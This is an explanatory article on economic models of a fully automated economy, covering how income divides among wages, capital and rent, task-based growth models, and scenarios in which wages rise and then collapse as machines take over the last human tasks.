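# Who is paid when machines produce everything: economic models of a fully automated economy

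## What full automation means and how income is divided

A fully automated economy is one in which machines can do every task in production, including building and repairing other machines. No such economy exists, so economists use mathematical models and thought experiments to study who would receive income in it, what would happen to wages and the return on capital, who would buy the output, and whether the economy would reach a stable state. The question dates back about two hundred years, and growth economists have taken it up again since the late 2010s because of advances in AI.

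In a fully automated economy, robots in a refrigerator factory assemble the refrigerators, while AI systems order the parts, set the prices and design next year's model. The steel mill, mine and power station that supply the factory also run without workers, as do the plants that build the robots. When someone buys a refrigerator, none of the money goes to wages, so who receives it?

### Every sale is somebody's income

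Suppose the factory's refrigerators sell for 100 units of money. The factory pays 55 to its suppliers and keeps 45. The suppliers pay 20 to the mine and keep 35, and the mine, which buys nothing, keeps 20. The amounts the firms keep add up to 100, the sale price of the refrigerators.

Each firm pays out the revenue it has left after buying from other firms in four forms. Wages go to workers. A return goes to the owners of capital, which is equipment made to help produce other things, such as robots, chips and the AI that runs on them. Rent goes to the owners of things whose supply nobody can increase, such as land. Profit, in the economist's narrow sense, is what remains for the firm's owners after every input has received its competitive price. Across the whole economy, wages, returns on capital, rents and profits add up to the value of everything sold to final buyers, which is called the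 national income identity. Statisticians use the same categories. The economist Wassily Leontief built tables showing what each American industry bought from every other, and their bottom rows covered labour compensation and the returns to capital and entrepreneurial services, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Leontief–BLS Partnership* (2001).

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which 60 go to wages, 30 to capital, 5 to rent and 5 to profit. (Wages have long taken about 60 percent of income, according to Dwarkesh Patel (2026) in his interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell.) Machines then take over every job, and wages fall to zero. For simplicity, output stays at 100. If all 100 units still sell, the other three payments must total 100, with perhaps 85 going to capital, 10 to rent and 5 to profit. That split is invented, and much of the economics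 of full automation is a debate about what it would be. Whether anyone would be left to buy the 100 units is a separate question about demand.

So the money paid for a refrigerator goes to the owners of the factory, its suppliers, the mine and the land, as long as the machines are property and own nothing themselves. The English economist David Ricardo reached this conclusion in a letter of June 1821, printed in *The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo*. If machinery could do all the work, he wrote, "Nobody would be entitled to consume any thing who was not a capitalist".

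How much this matters to a household depends on what it owns. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) quotes Leontief's example of a prosperous Iowa farm family. Over fifty years of mechanization, the family's wage income, counted at the going hourly rate, barely rose and may have fallen, while the income from its machinery rose much more. The family hardly noticed the change because it received both. But Conversable Economist points out that Leontief had picked a family that stayed in farming. About 90 percent of its neighbours left over the same period, and they kept no share of the machinery.

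### What determines the shares

The labour share is the fraction of total income that workers receive as wages, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to the owners of capital. To explain these shares, economists start from a production function, which gives the output obtainable from any combination of inputs. A simple one multiplies the number of machines by the number of workers and takes the square root, so 100 machines and 100 workers produce an output of 100.

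Adding one worker raises output from 100 to about 100.5. That extra half unit is the marginal product of labour. Under competition it is also the wage, because a firm that paid more would lose money on its last worker, and a firm that paid less would lose its workers to a rival. The hundred workers therefore earn 50 in all, and the owners of the hundred machines earn 50 by the same reasoning, leaving no profit. A firm without close rivals can make a profit.

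How income shares change as machines multiply depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If firms use 2 percent more machines per worker when machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to labour, the elasticity is 2. The scarcer input gains income share if the elasticity is below 1, and the more plentiful input gains share if it is above 1.

In the earlier example, the economy produces 100 units of output. Workers receive 60 in wages and capital receives the other 40, counting rent and profit as capital income. The next example has four times as many machines and the same number of workers.

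| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 143 | 122 | 86% |
| 1 | 174 | 104 | 60% |
| 2 | 196 | 84 | 43% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 220 | 60 | 27% |

The labour share falls sharply towards the bottom of the table, yet total wages stay at or above the original 60 because output grows enough to offset the decline. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the formal models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) derive the general rule that more capital never lowers the marginal product of labour when labour and capital are the only inputs and doubling both doubles output. Important exceptions arise when land becomes scarce, or when owners shift their capital out of the equipment that people work with and into robots.

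The evidence that Trammell and Korinek cite suggests that the elasticity today is no higher than 1, which would explain why wages still receive a share of income after two centuries of accumulating machines. Full automation would move the economy to the bottom row of the table.

### Partial, asymptotic and full automation

Many models treat production as a long list of tasks, some of which machines can do. Automation is partial when people are still necessary for many of the tasks. It is asymptotic when the share of tasks that machines can do approaches 100 percent but people are still necessary for some tasks at any date. It is full when machines can do every task.

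*Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief 1979) has an example that suggests 99.9 percent automation differs greatly from full automation. A million long-distance telephone calls had once taken several thousand switchboard operators, ten years later several hundred, and by the time Leontief wrote, a few dozen. Calls per operator rise with every dismissal but stay finite until the last operator leaves, when they become infinite. Only then can the exchange run without a person and without a wage bill.

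In growth models, the people who do the last unautomated tasks can keep earning a large part of income if those tasks are bottlenecks. A bottleneck task is one that must expand, or become ever more expensive, if output is to keep growing. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) gives conditions under which the capital share stays constant and well below 100 percent even with near-complete automation. Jones and Tonetti call bottleneck tasks "weak links" and find that they also keep growth from speeding up quickly. None of these results applies to an economy with no human tasks left.

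Trammell points out in the interview with Patel that, by a strict standard, no good has yet been fully automated. A robot may do the last step, but people helped make the robot, its parts, and the machines that made those parts. Across the whole supply chain, capital's share of the value of American computers and electronics is around 50 percent and has been very stable.

Full automation means that machines can do all work, but people might keep working for two reasons. First, machines may cost more than workers. Ricardo observed that machinery is often not worth using until wages rise. Trammell and Korinek give the modern version of this argument: if machines able to do all work can be built at some price, however high, and wages keep rising, the machines eventually become cheaper than workers. Second, buyers value some goods and services, such as live performance, partly because a person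 provides them. Spending on these human-intrinsic goods might grow as buyers reach satiation in everything else, meaning that having more of it adds little or nothing they value. But human-intrinsic goods might remain a small part of the economy if machines keep supplying new things that people want.

Machines that can do all of production can also build more machines. If machines and workers are perfect substitutes, output is AK + BL, where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are the output of one machine and one worker. As machines multiply, BL becomes a trivial part of the total, and output is close to AK. Economists call this an AK economy. Output is proportional to capital, and adding capital does not lower the return on it. If each machine builds another every year, the owners reinvest everything and nothing wears out, one machine becomes two, then four,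 then eight, and the eighth is as productive as the first.

If machines automate only research, they improve technology, but factories still need people, who still earn wages. Trammell and Korinek find the effect on growth much harder to predict than that of automating production. It is more likely to be moderate in the long run, but also more likely to be more explosive, depending on how fast new ideas get harder to find and how well research can be divided among many machines working at once. If machines do both research and production, they build more machines and also improve them.

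### Three meanings of a stable limit

"Stable" can mean that prices and incomes clear markets, so that whatever people and firms want to sell at the going prices finds a buyer. A labour market can clear even at a wage that nobody can live on. Something similar happened to horses, and it did not require any market to fail. *Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recounts how the American horse population had fallen 85 percent below its peak by 1960. Feed had become cheaper, but a horse's work on the farm or the road was no longer worth the full cost of its upkeep.

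Growth economists more often use "equilibrium" to mean that the growth rate and the shares of income settle down. In industrial economies, output per person has grown at a fairly constant rate and the labour share has stayed fairly constant, two regularities known as the Kaldor facts after the economist Nicholas Kaldor. But the labour share can settle at zero as well as at 60 percent, and in the AK economy the growth rate levels off only if A does. If each machine builds more machines every year than it did the year before, growth keeps accelerating, even though every market may clear.

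Finally, a limit might be stable in the sense that the production loop keeps running without human buyers. Mines supply smelters, smelters supply robot plants, and robot plants supply mines. Patel describes much of a machine-only economy as a closed loop of this kind, since machines create no demand for services such as coffee from a human barista. Such a loop could in principle continue with nobody consuming anything. An economy with steady income shares might still stop if its human customers stopped buying.

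### From Ricardo to the growth models of AI

Ricardo had long believed that machinery benefited every class, but he retracted this in a chapter added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. In it, he imagines a capitalist with £20,000 who spends £13,000 of it on wages each year and makes a yearly profit of £2,000. The capitalist sets half his men to build a machine. The next year his capital and profit are the same, so he has no reason to object, but £7,500 of the capital is now in the machine and only £5,500 is left for wages. Ricardo's disciple J. R. McCulloch protested that a machine that makes goods cheaper must benefit everyone. Ricardo answered that it benefits every class of buyers "as buyers", but that the question was how many buyers would remain. In Ricardo's example, unlike most modern ones, total output falls. He also expected new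 savings to restore the demand for labour in time, and he opposed discouraging machinery, partly because the capital would go abroad.

Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, was more optimistic. He gave the name "technological unemployment" to the joblessness that results when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought it "a temporary phase of maladjustment" on the way to a fifteen-hour week, and did not discuss who would own the machines. Leontief did worry about ownership. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, Leontief (1983) expected the human role in production to shrink as the role of horses had when tractors replaced them, though he had also written that people, unlike horses, can reason and vote. Unemployment did not rise steadily as he predicted. The American rate was above 10 percent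 when he published his best-known essay on the subject in 1982, and Conversable Economist lists several later periods when it was 5.5 percent or less.

Economists needed models that explained why the pessimists had been wrong so far without assuming that they always would be. In an early model by Joseph Zeira, automation steadily raises both growth and the capital share. Aghion, Jones and Jones note that this does not fit the Kaldor facts. In *The race between machines and humans*, Acemoglu and Restrepo answer the horse comparison with new tasks: as machines take over old work, more complex work appears in which people have the advantage. Their full model, in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), has two possible long-run outcomes. If capital is cheap enough relative to wages, machines take over every task. Otherwise, automation and new tasks advance together along a stable path. Trammell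 and Korinek doubt that new tasks can protect wage earners indefinitely, because people have a finite set of abilities and a machine that has all of them can do the new tasks too.

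## How production changes as the last tasks are automated

In a task model of the whole economy, machines do a share b of the tasks, which range from mining ore to delivering refrigerators, and people do the rest. Doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing another, so a warehouse full of refrigerators is worth little if nobody can deliver them.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* turns this picture into a formula. One unit of capital can do one unit of any automated task, and one worker can do one unit of any other task. Firms spread their K units of capital evenly over the automated tasks and their L workers evenly over the rest, so each automated task gets K/b units of work and each human task gets L/(1 − b). Output, Y, is a kind of average of the two amounts:

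Y = A [ b (K/b)^ρ + (1 − b) (L/(1 − b))^ρ ]^(1/ρ)

Here A is the general level of technology, and ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = A / [ b²/K + (1 − b)²/L ]

This kind of average is closer to the smaller amount than an ordinary average is. Suppose machines do 90 percent of the tasks, each automated task gets 90 units of work, and each human task gets 10. If A is 1, output is 50, whereas an ordinary average would be 82.

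Under competition, each input earns its marginal product, so the ratio of capital income to labour income is (b/(1 − b))² × L/K. Automation raises this ratio, while more capital per worker lowers it.

| Tasks done by machines | Capital per worker | Output per worker | Capital income ÷ labour income | Labour share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10% | 1 |
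| 90% | 81 | 50 | 1 | 50% | 25 |

Output rises fivefold from the top row to the middle row, and the owners of capital get all of the gain. In the bottom row, machines still do 90 percent of the tasks, but there are nine times as many machines, and workers again receive half of a much larger income. Automating 90 percent of the tasks can therefore leave the labour share unchanged.

### Why the remaining human tasks become expensive

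Suppose machines make a refrigerator at a cost of 400 and people deliver it at a cost of 100. Better and more plentiful machines then cut the cost of making it to 40. Delivery has not improved and still costs 100, but its share of the total cost has risen from 20 percent to 71 percent.

The economist William Baumol described this effect, known as the cost disease, in 1967. Industries whose productivity grows fast, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while industries that improve slowly take up a growing share. Aghion, Jones and Jones suggest that automation may drive this shift: machines make some goods cheap, people do not buy enough extra to make up for the lower price, and spending moves towards whatever still needs human work.

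Some evidence suggests that the past looked like this. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that 87 percent of American productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but had taken over no more tasks. When machines improve only at a fixed set of tasks, the tasks that people do slowly soon limit output, so most of the gain came from automating more tasks. The data are the weak point, because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks firms had automated in which year, a step they themselves call heroic.

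All of this depends on tasks being poor substitutes for each other. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) set the elasticity at 0.5, a value that comes from a study of three broad groups of occupations. They note that other estimates fall both below and above 1, and that Jones and Tonetti assume an even lower value than 0.5. With an elasticity of 2, the labour share in the bottom row of the table would be about 4 percent instead of 50 percent, and adding more machines would reduce it further.

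### The race between automation and capital

At an elasticity of 0.5, the capital needed to keep the labour share at one half rises steeply as the last tasks are automated. It is 81 units per worker when machines do 90 percent of the tasks, 9,801 when they do 99 percent, and 998,001 when they do 99.9 percent. Each time the share of tasks done by humans falls to a tenth of its previous level, the capital needed rises roughly a hundredfold.

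Aghion, Jones and Jones simulate asymptotic automation, in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The capital share starts at zero, rises, and levels off at about one third, so people eventually earn about two thirds of all income for doing a vanishing share of the tasks. In a footnote, they add, crediting Pascual Restrepo, that the capital share goes to 100 percent if automation is too fast relative to investment.

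How fast is too fast? Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, work out the threshold for a fixed number of workers. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks at a rate θ per year, capital has to grow at θ/(1 − σ) to hold the labour share steady, which is 2θ when the elasticity is 0.5. But there is a limit to how fast capital can grow. Near full automation K units of capital can produce at most about AK units of output. If households save a fraction s of that, and a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year, capital grows no faster than sA − δ. So labour keeps a share of income in the long run only if

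θ < (1 − σ)(sA − δ)

In Korinek and Suh's numerical example, each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year, and 10 percent of capital wears out annually. Households eventually save 56 percent of output because the return on capital is high. Capital then grows by 18 percent a year, and labour keeps a share of income if machines take over less than 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

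Few economies, however, save anything like 56 percent of output. If households saved 25 percent and everything else stayed the same, capital would grow by 2.5 percent a year and the threshold would drop to 1.25 percent. The historical rate of automation, which Korinek and Suh put at about 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year, would be only just below it.

Wages can keep growing forever even as the labour share tends to zero. In the original example, this happens if machines take over between 9 and 18 percent of the remaining tasks a year, because output then grows faster than wages. (Korinek and Suh's printed proposition has the labour share going to one in this range, but their proof gives zero.) Above 18 percent, capital accumulation cannot keep up with automation, and the wage falls to the return on a machine.

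The model also assumes that any worker can move to any remaining task. If some cannot, Korinek and Suh find that the high wages go to an ever smaller group at the top, while everyone else earns what a machine earns. The steady outcome in Aghion, Jones and Jones's simulation also requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress. When they instead let other technology improve by 2 percent a year and choose the pace of automation that holds the capital share constant, growth speeds up throughout the 150-year simulation. In general, they expect the capital share, the growth rate or both to drift upwards unless machines improve at exactly the pace that offsets automation.

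Labour's share of income can also fall within a few years, long before the economy nears full automation. In the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the labour share drops from 60 percent to 45 percent. When a machine takes over a task, the entire wage bill for that task goes to capital, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker. New capital takes time to build, so owners of existing capital also earn a higher return in the meantime. Korinek and colleagues attach no probability to this scenario, and they leave out rapid progress in robotics.

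### What happens at 100 percent

The next table isolates the effect of automation by holding capital fixed at nine units per worker. It uses the same formula and changes only the share of tasks that machines can do.

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 68% | 6.5 | 4.3 | 67% |
| 80% | 9 | 3.2 | 36% |
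| 90% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 100% | 10 | 1 | 10% |

As automation spreads, wages rise and then fall. At first, automation puts plentiful capital to use and lets people concentrate on fewer tasks, so each human task gets more labor and the whole economy becomes more productive. Later, wages fall because too many people are doing too few tasks. Aghion, Jones and Jones describe the same two effects as equivalent to having more workers and less capital, when tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

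At 90 percent in this example, each human task gets the same amount of work as each automated one, and people are no longer scarce. Beyond that point, more automation changes nothing because there are too few machines to do every task that can be automated. Some people go back to doing those tasks and earn what a machine would earn for the same work.

Korinek and Suh show that this happens whenever capital per worker is at or below b/(1 − b), whatever the elasticity, though the elasticity affects how sharply wages fall. In one of their examples, with ten units of capital per worker and an elasticity of only 0.2, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks. By the time machines can do 91 percent, wages have fallen by about 85 percent.

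As long as some tasks remain human, there is a way back. Build enough capital and people become scarce again. At full automation that way closes, because b/(1 − b) is infinite and no amount of capital can exceed it. Output is now

Y = A(K + L)

and a worker adds exactly what one more unit of capital would add.

Wages can fall sharply if the last tasks are automated late. In the economy with 99 percent automation and 9,801 units of capital per worker, output per worker is 5,000 and the wage is 2,500. If machines then take over the last 1 percent of tasks, output per worker nearly doubles to 9,802, but the wage falls to 1. The owners of capital gain more than the workers lose, so a large enough transfer could leave everybody better off, but the market would not make that transfer on its own.

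Korinek and Suh make the same point with the factor price frontier, which is the set of all combinations of wages and returns on capital that a given technology allows. When machines do 90 percent of tasks (again with A as 1 and an elasticity of 0.5), the wage can lie anywhere from 1 up to a ceiling of 100, depending on how much capital there is. The ceiling keeps rising as automation nears completion, reaching 10,000 at 99 percent, but at 100 percent the only possible combination is a wage of 1 and a return on capital of 1.

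The wage is 1 in these examples because one unit of capital always does the work of one worker. If the machines that replace a worker get cheaper, the wage falls too. Restrepo (2025) finds that the wage tends towards the cost of the computing resources needed to reproduce the worker's work.

This also leads to the AK economy. As machines multiply, L becomes negligible in A(K + L), and output approaches AK. In an ordinary economy, each extra machine adds less than the last because there are fewer people to work with it. Here a machine needs no people, so the return on capital, and with it the interest rate, need not fall as capital accumulates.

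The effects of automation depend on which tasks still need people. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines build machines without human help, but consumer goods still need people. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in making consumer goods is 1, consumption can grow very quickly while labour's share of the income from those goods stays constant. Trammell and Korinek treat this case as a technical possibility and set it aside. If the elasticity is above 1, labour's share falls towards zero as capital accumulates. If it is below 1, the need for human work limits consumption growth, however fast the machines multiply.

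### Does the list of human tasks have an end?

The outcome depends on whether machines eventually automate 100 percent of tasks or only get closer and closer to it. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, preferably measured by the amount of computation a machine needs to do them. These tasks are much smaller than the ones in a job description. "Teach economics", for instance, breaks down into recalling a theory, preparing a slide, noticing a puzzled face and many others. The maximum complexity that machines can handle grows exponentially, so they automate every task in finite time if there is a most complex one, but never finish if the ranking goes on forever.

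They simulate four versions, all starting with machines doing 61 percent of tasks and workers earning 66 percent of income.

| Scenario | Tasks left to people | What happens to output and wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1 percent a year, never reaching zero | Output grows about 2 percent a year, and wages nearly keep up |
| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before full automation; growth reaches 18 percent a year |
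| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | The same, with wages collapsing after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Fall quickly, but a long tail remains | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With these numbers, the wage falls by almost two thirds in the two scenarios with full automation, from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5. Korinek and Suh prove that the wage ends at the same level however much households save.

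An economist living in one of these scenarios would have trouble telling which one it was from wages alone. Wages rise at first in both business as usual and the baseline AGI scenario, so a decade of wage growth would prove little. A wage collapse would not be conclusive either, because wages recover in the last scenario once capital catches up. Business as usual also becomes worse for workers when Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, that accounts for 10 percent of income. The resource slows capital accumulation, so wages peak after about 10 years and labor stops being scarce after 25.

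One argument that the list of tasks is finite is that the human brain can only do a finite amount of computation. If computation makes a task hard for machines, and computing power keeps growing, then machines must eventually be able to do even the hardest task that any person can do. New kinds of work would not change this much if, as Korinek and Suh argue, new jobs recombine old elementary tasks. Writing prompts for AI systems is a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the answer and judging whether it will do. Jones and Tonetti also assume a fixed list, and treat progress as new ways of doing old tasks. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Jones and Tonetti point out that if every task is essential, adding a new one could easily reduce output.

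I would put less weight on the ranking itself.

Ranking tasks by complexity alone leaves out the cost of robots, the shortage of data about work that nobody writes down, and the difference between doing a task and doing it reliably. These factors mostly delay automation rather than prevent it, because rising wages eventually make even expensive machines worth buying.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example of work that might be automated last. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Choosing a hypothesis is also a cognitive task, though, and there is no inherent reason machines could never do it. Jones concludes only that the large gains will come late, because machines must take over the vast majority of the weak links before growth speeds up.

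Law and custom offer a stronger reason to think that machines will never take over some tasks. A society might insist on human judges, priests and lawmakers even when machines could do the work, and Korinek and Suh show that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing. (Human-intrinsic goods are different because demand for them comes from taste, not rules.) But they doubt that all such jobs would last. If AI judges proved measurably fairer, it would be hard to defend keeping human ones, and robot priests might become impossible to tell from people.

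Holding back automation also sacrifices more output every year. Korinek and Suh consider a government that wants wages to grow as fast as possible in the 20-year scenario. It lets automation run freely for 14 years and then slows it to 9 percent of the remaining tasks a year. Wages grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first but eventually reaches almost everything the economy could have produced, and any country that abandoned the policy could gain that output.

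Labour's share of income stays above zero only if people still do some bottleneck work, meaning work that growth depends on. Restrepo expects the economy to automate all bottleneck work, while perhaps leaving people some supplementary work, which growth can do without. In that case, people could keep their jobs forever and still see their share of income go to zero. For example, a legislature of a few hundred members can pass laws for an economy of any size, so their salaries would add little to labour's share.

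## What people would earn when machines can do their work

People can still earn a wage when a machine can do their job. Suppose a clerk can check a hospital's records, and an AI system can do the same work with an hour of computing. Having the clerk do it frees that hour for other work, such as searching for a new drug. The hospital would therefore pay the clerk up to the price of an hour of computing, which is more than zero unless computing is free.

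In *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo models an economy based on this idea. He assumes that AI developers eventually learn how to turn computing power into every kind of work, which is his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the stock of computing power grows without limit. For physical work, computing power means computing and energy together, and the computers control the machinery. Each kind of work requires its own amount of computing power. A therapist's work might require an enormous amount, but Restrepo assumes the amount is finite, arguing that enough computing can make up for a missing human touch.

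### A wage measured in computing power

Restrepo suggests that bottleneck work includes producing energy and food, delivering goods, advancing science and keeping order. He suggests that supplementary work, which the economy can grow without, may include arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support, the work of judges and academic economics.

Machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. If people alone delivered the machines' growing output, the price of a delivery would rise until it exceeded the cost of the computing a machine needs to do it, and machines would start making deliveries too. The price of supplementary work does not rise in this way, so people may remain the only ones who do some of it.

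In a simple example, an economy has 100 workers, 10,000 units of computing and two tasks, calculation and delivery. Output is the square root of the product of the amounts of calculation and delivery. One unit of computing does one unit of calculation, and a worker can do one unit of either task. At first computers cannot deliver, so all the workers do delivery, and output is the square root of 10,000 × 100, which is 1,000. Half goes to the workers, who earn 5 each.

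Now computers learn to deliver, and four units of computing can replace one worker. The 100 workers are worth 400 units of computing, so the economy has the equivalent of 10,400 units. It does best to put half into each task. That gives 5,200 units of calculation and 1,300 of delivery, and output rises to 2,600. With Q for computing and L for workers, the formula for output has changed:

Before: Y = √(Q × L)

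After: Y = (Q + 4L) / 4

Computing and labour used to multiply each other, so every new computer made workers more valuable. Now their contributions to output are just added together. An extra unit of computing adds a quarter of a unit of output, and an extra worker adds 1 unit, as much as four units of computing. So the wage has dropped from 5 to 1, and it stays at 1 if computing doubles to 20,000 units and output rises to 5,100.

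Restrepo proves that this happens for a wide range of production functions. If all work is bottleneck work, output approaches

Y = A(Q + cL)

where A is the output of one unit of computing and c is the computing needed to replace one worker. The wage is A × c. In the full model c differs from one skill to another, and people with a given skill specialise in whichever of their tasks saves the most computing.

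People in supplementary work that isn't automated earn less than this. If they earned more, firms would automate the work. Restrepo proves that people may keep some supplementary work because there are so many people to do it that their wages are too low to make automation worthwhile. He raises only as a possibility that most human work will escape automation because it is not important enough to replace, but Fortune (2026) reported this as the paper's argument.

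Some work may be impossible for machines to replicate. In *Discussion*, their published comments on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) give the example of athletes, because spectators pay to see a human struggle. They add that this barely affects the result for growth, since output can keep rising as long as machines can do enough of the other tasks.

### When labour's share falls below half

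In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income can be no larger than the human share of all computing power, counting brains as computers:

labour share ≤ cL / (Q + cL)

To gauge this limit, he uses estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. Eight billion people would then perform between 8 × 10²⁴ and 8 × 10²⁷. The world's computers can now perform about 10²¹, and he cites an estimate that they could reach 10⁵⁴ in the long run.

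| World computing, operations a second | Highest possible labour share if a brain does 10¹⁵ | Highest possible labour share if a brain does 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ (present estimate) | 99.99% | nearly 100% |
| 8 × 10²⁴ | 50% | 99.9% |
| 8 × 10²⁷ | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10⁵⁴ | effectively zero | effectively zero |

The world's computers match between a thousand and a million human brains in computing power, according to a 2023 estimate, so the limit has no effect yet. Labour's share must fall below half once computers exceed all human brains combined, which would take between 8,000 and 8 million times as much computing power as in 2023. World computing power grew about a thousandfold between 2007 and 2023. If it kept growing at that pace, it would reach the lower threshold around 2044 and the higher one around 2060.

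The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that a job takes as much computing as the brain of the person doing it. A pocket calculator does an accountant's sums with a tiny fraction of the operations in the accountant's brain. If software could do every job with a thousandth of the brain's operations, the lower threshold would be only eight times present computing. For a given value of computing, the wage would also be a thousandth as high, because each worker would save only a thousandth as much computing.

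### The zone without AI

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group cannot earn less after AGI than before it. In the proof, a small group of workers, with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce, moves to a zone without AI and produces things in the old way. Restrepo then compares what they would make there with what the rest of the economy would lose when they leave.

The argument needs four premises. First, competition makes the economy efficient, so no rearrangement of workers and computers could raise total output. Second, production has constant returns to scale, so 1 percent of the workers can produce 1 percent of the old output. Third, labour was the old economy's only scarce input, so all output went to wages. Fourth, workers earn their marginal product, so when they leave, the AI economy loses exactly what it was paying them. If total wages were now lower than in the old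 economy, the group would produce more in the zone than the AI economy lost. Moving them would raise total output, which contradicts the first premise.

In the example with two tasks, 100 workers without computers would do 50 units of each task and produce 50 units of output, or half a unit per worker. After full automation each worker earns 1 unit, which is consistent with the proof. But each earned 5 units just before computers could make deliveries.

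The result depends on the third premise, because the old economy in the proof has no computing, whereas an economy like today's already uses a great deal. To live as before, each worker in the zone would need 100 units of computing, and with them could still produce 10 units of output. Computing used to rent for 0.05 a unit, or 5 in all, which left 5 for the worker. It now rents for 0.25 a unit because it can also deliver, so the same 100 units cost 25, far more than the 10 the worker could produce. Average wages are therefore higher than in a world without computers, but they may be much lower than they were just before full automation. Thompson and colleagues object on similar grounds. They find it unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation, and consider the benefit to workers "much less assured" than Restrepo does.

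The same premise fails if production needs land, minerals or energy, because the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo concedes this, but he expects AI to help expand their supply and points out that wages and returns to land combined would still rise. That combined rise does not help a worker who owns no land.

Even where the proof holds, it covers only workers' total wages. If surgeons' combined wages rise from 60 to 110 and translators' fall from 40 to 10, workers as a group gain 20. The translators could not avoid this loss by moving to a zone of their own, because translators alone cannot reproduce an economy.

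Thompson and colleagues doubt two more of the premises. The first is constant returns, which may fail because Restrepo's production function includes what consumers want as well as what firms can make, and consumers do not buy proportionally more of everything as they get richer. The second is that workers are paid their marginal product. Extreme inequality might give the owners of AI enough political power to pay them less.

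### Gradual and sudden transitions

How wages change on the way to full automation depends on whether scarce computing or a lack of know-how delays it. In the two-task economy, suppose engineers know from the start how to automate deliveries, but computing is scarce. A worker earns 0.5 when the economy has 100 units of computing and 1 when it has 400. At that point a machine delivery costs as much as a human one, so firms start to automate, and the wage stops rising but never falls. If engineers discover the method only when the economy has 10,000 units, the wage first climbs to 5 and then drops immediately to 1, the same wage workers end up with in the first case.

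Restrepo calls these the compute-binding and algorithm-binding transitions. When computing power is the limit, firms automate the tasks of each occupation in order, starting with those that need the least computing. Wages in the occupation dip while people move out of a newly automated task, then recover as computing grows and makes their remaining tasks more valuable. Firms automate the task that needs the most computing last, and only when the wage has risen to the cost of that computing, so nobody suffers a sudden loss, and total wages rise throughout.

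When a lack of algorithms limits automation, firms adopt each new method as soon as it works. Each discovery can make wages jump up or down, but the last one in an occupation always lowers them. Until then, workers can move to another task that machines can't do, and they earn extra because they are scarce. Once no such task remains, their wage falls at once to the value of the computing that would replace them.

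Thompson and colleagues expect limits on computing to delay the automation of some tasks and limits on algorithms to delay others. They cite research by David Autor and Thompson which found that wages have historically fallen when automation took over mainly the most expert tasks in a job. This is bad news for anyone counting on gradual automation, in which the most demanding tasks are automated last.

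### Models in which wages fall

Other economists have described economies in which better machines leave most people permanently worse off. In *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012), people live for two periods. The young are unskilled and earn only a wage. They spend half and invest the other half in machines and skills, which provide their income in old age. Machines can do all unskilled work, but production still needs skilled people. Then every machine unexpectedly becomes ten times as productive.

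| | Before | When machines improve | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 18.11 | 51.88 | 22.66 |
| Wage of a young worker | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 |
| Stock of machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| Stock of skills | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.44 |

The people who are old when the improvement happens own all the machines and skills, and their lifetime well-being nearly doubles. Every later generation is worse off. The young earn less, so they save less, and the next generation starts with fewer machines and skills. In the long run, lifetime well-being is a fifth lower than before the improvement, even though output is higher.

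Trammell and Korinek's rule that more capital never lowers wages does not apply here, because there is a third input, skill, and machines substitute for unskilled workers while making skilled workers more productive. Sachs and Kotlikoff find that the unskilled wage falls if machines replace unskilled workers easily enough. If the elasticity of substitution between skilled work and everything else is 1, and skilled workers receive 40 percent of income, the unskilled wage falls when the elasticity between machines and unskilled workers is above 2.5, and in the example that elasticity is infinite.

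They also show that every generation can end up better off than before if the government takes about a fifth of the machines from the old and pays the earnings to the young. The wage still falls to 2.03, and the gain comes entirely from the payments.

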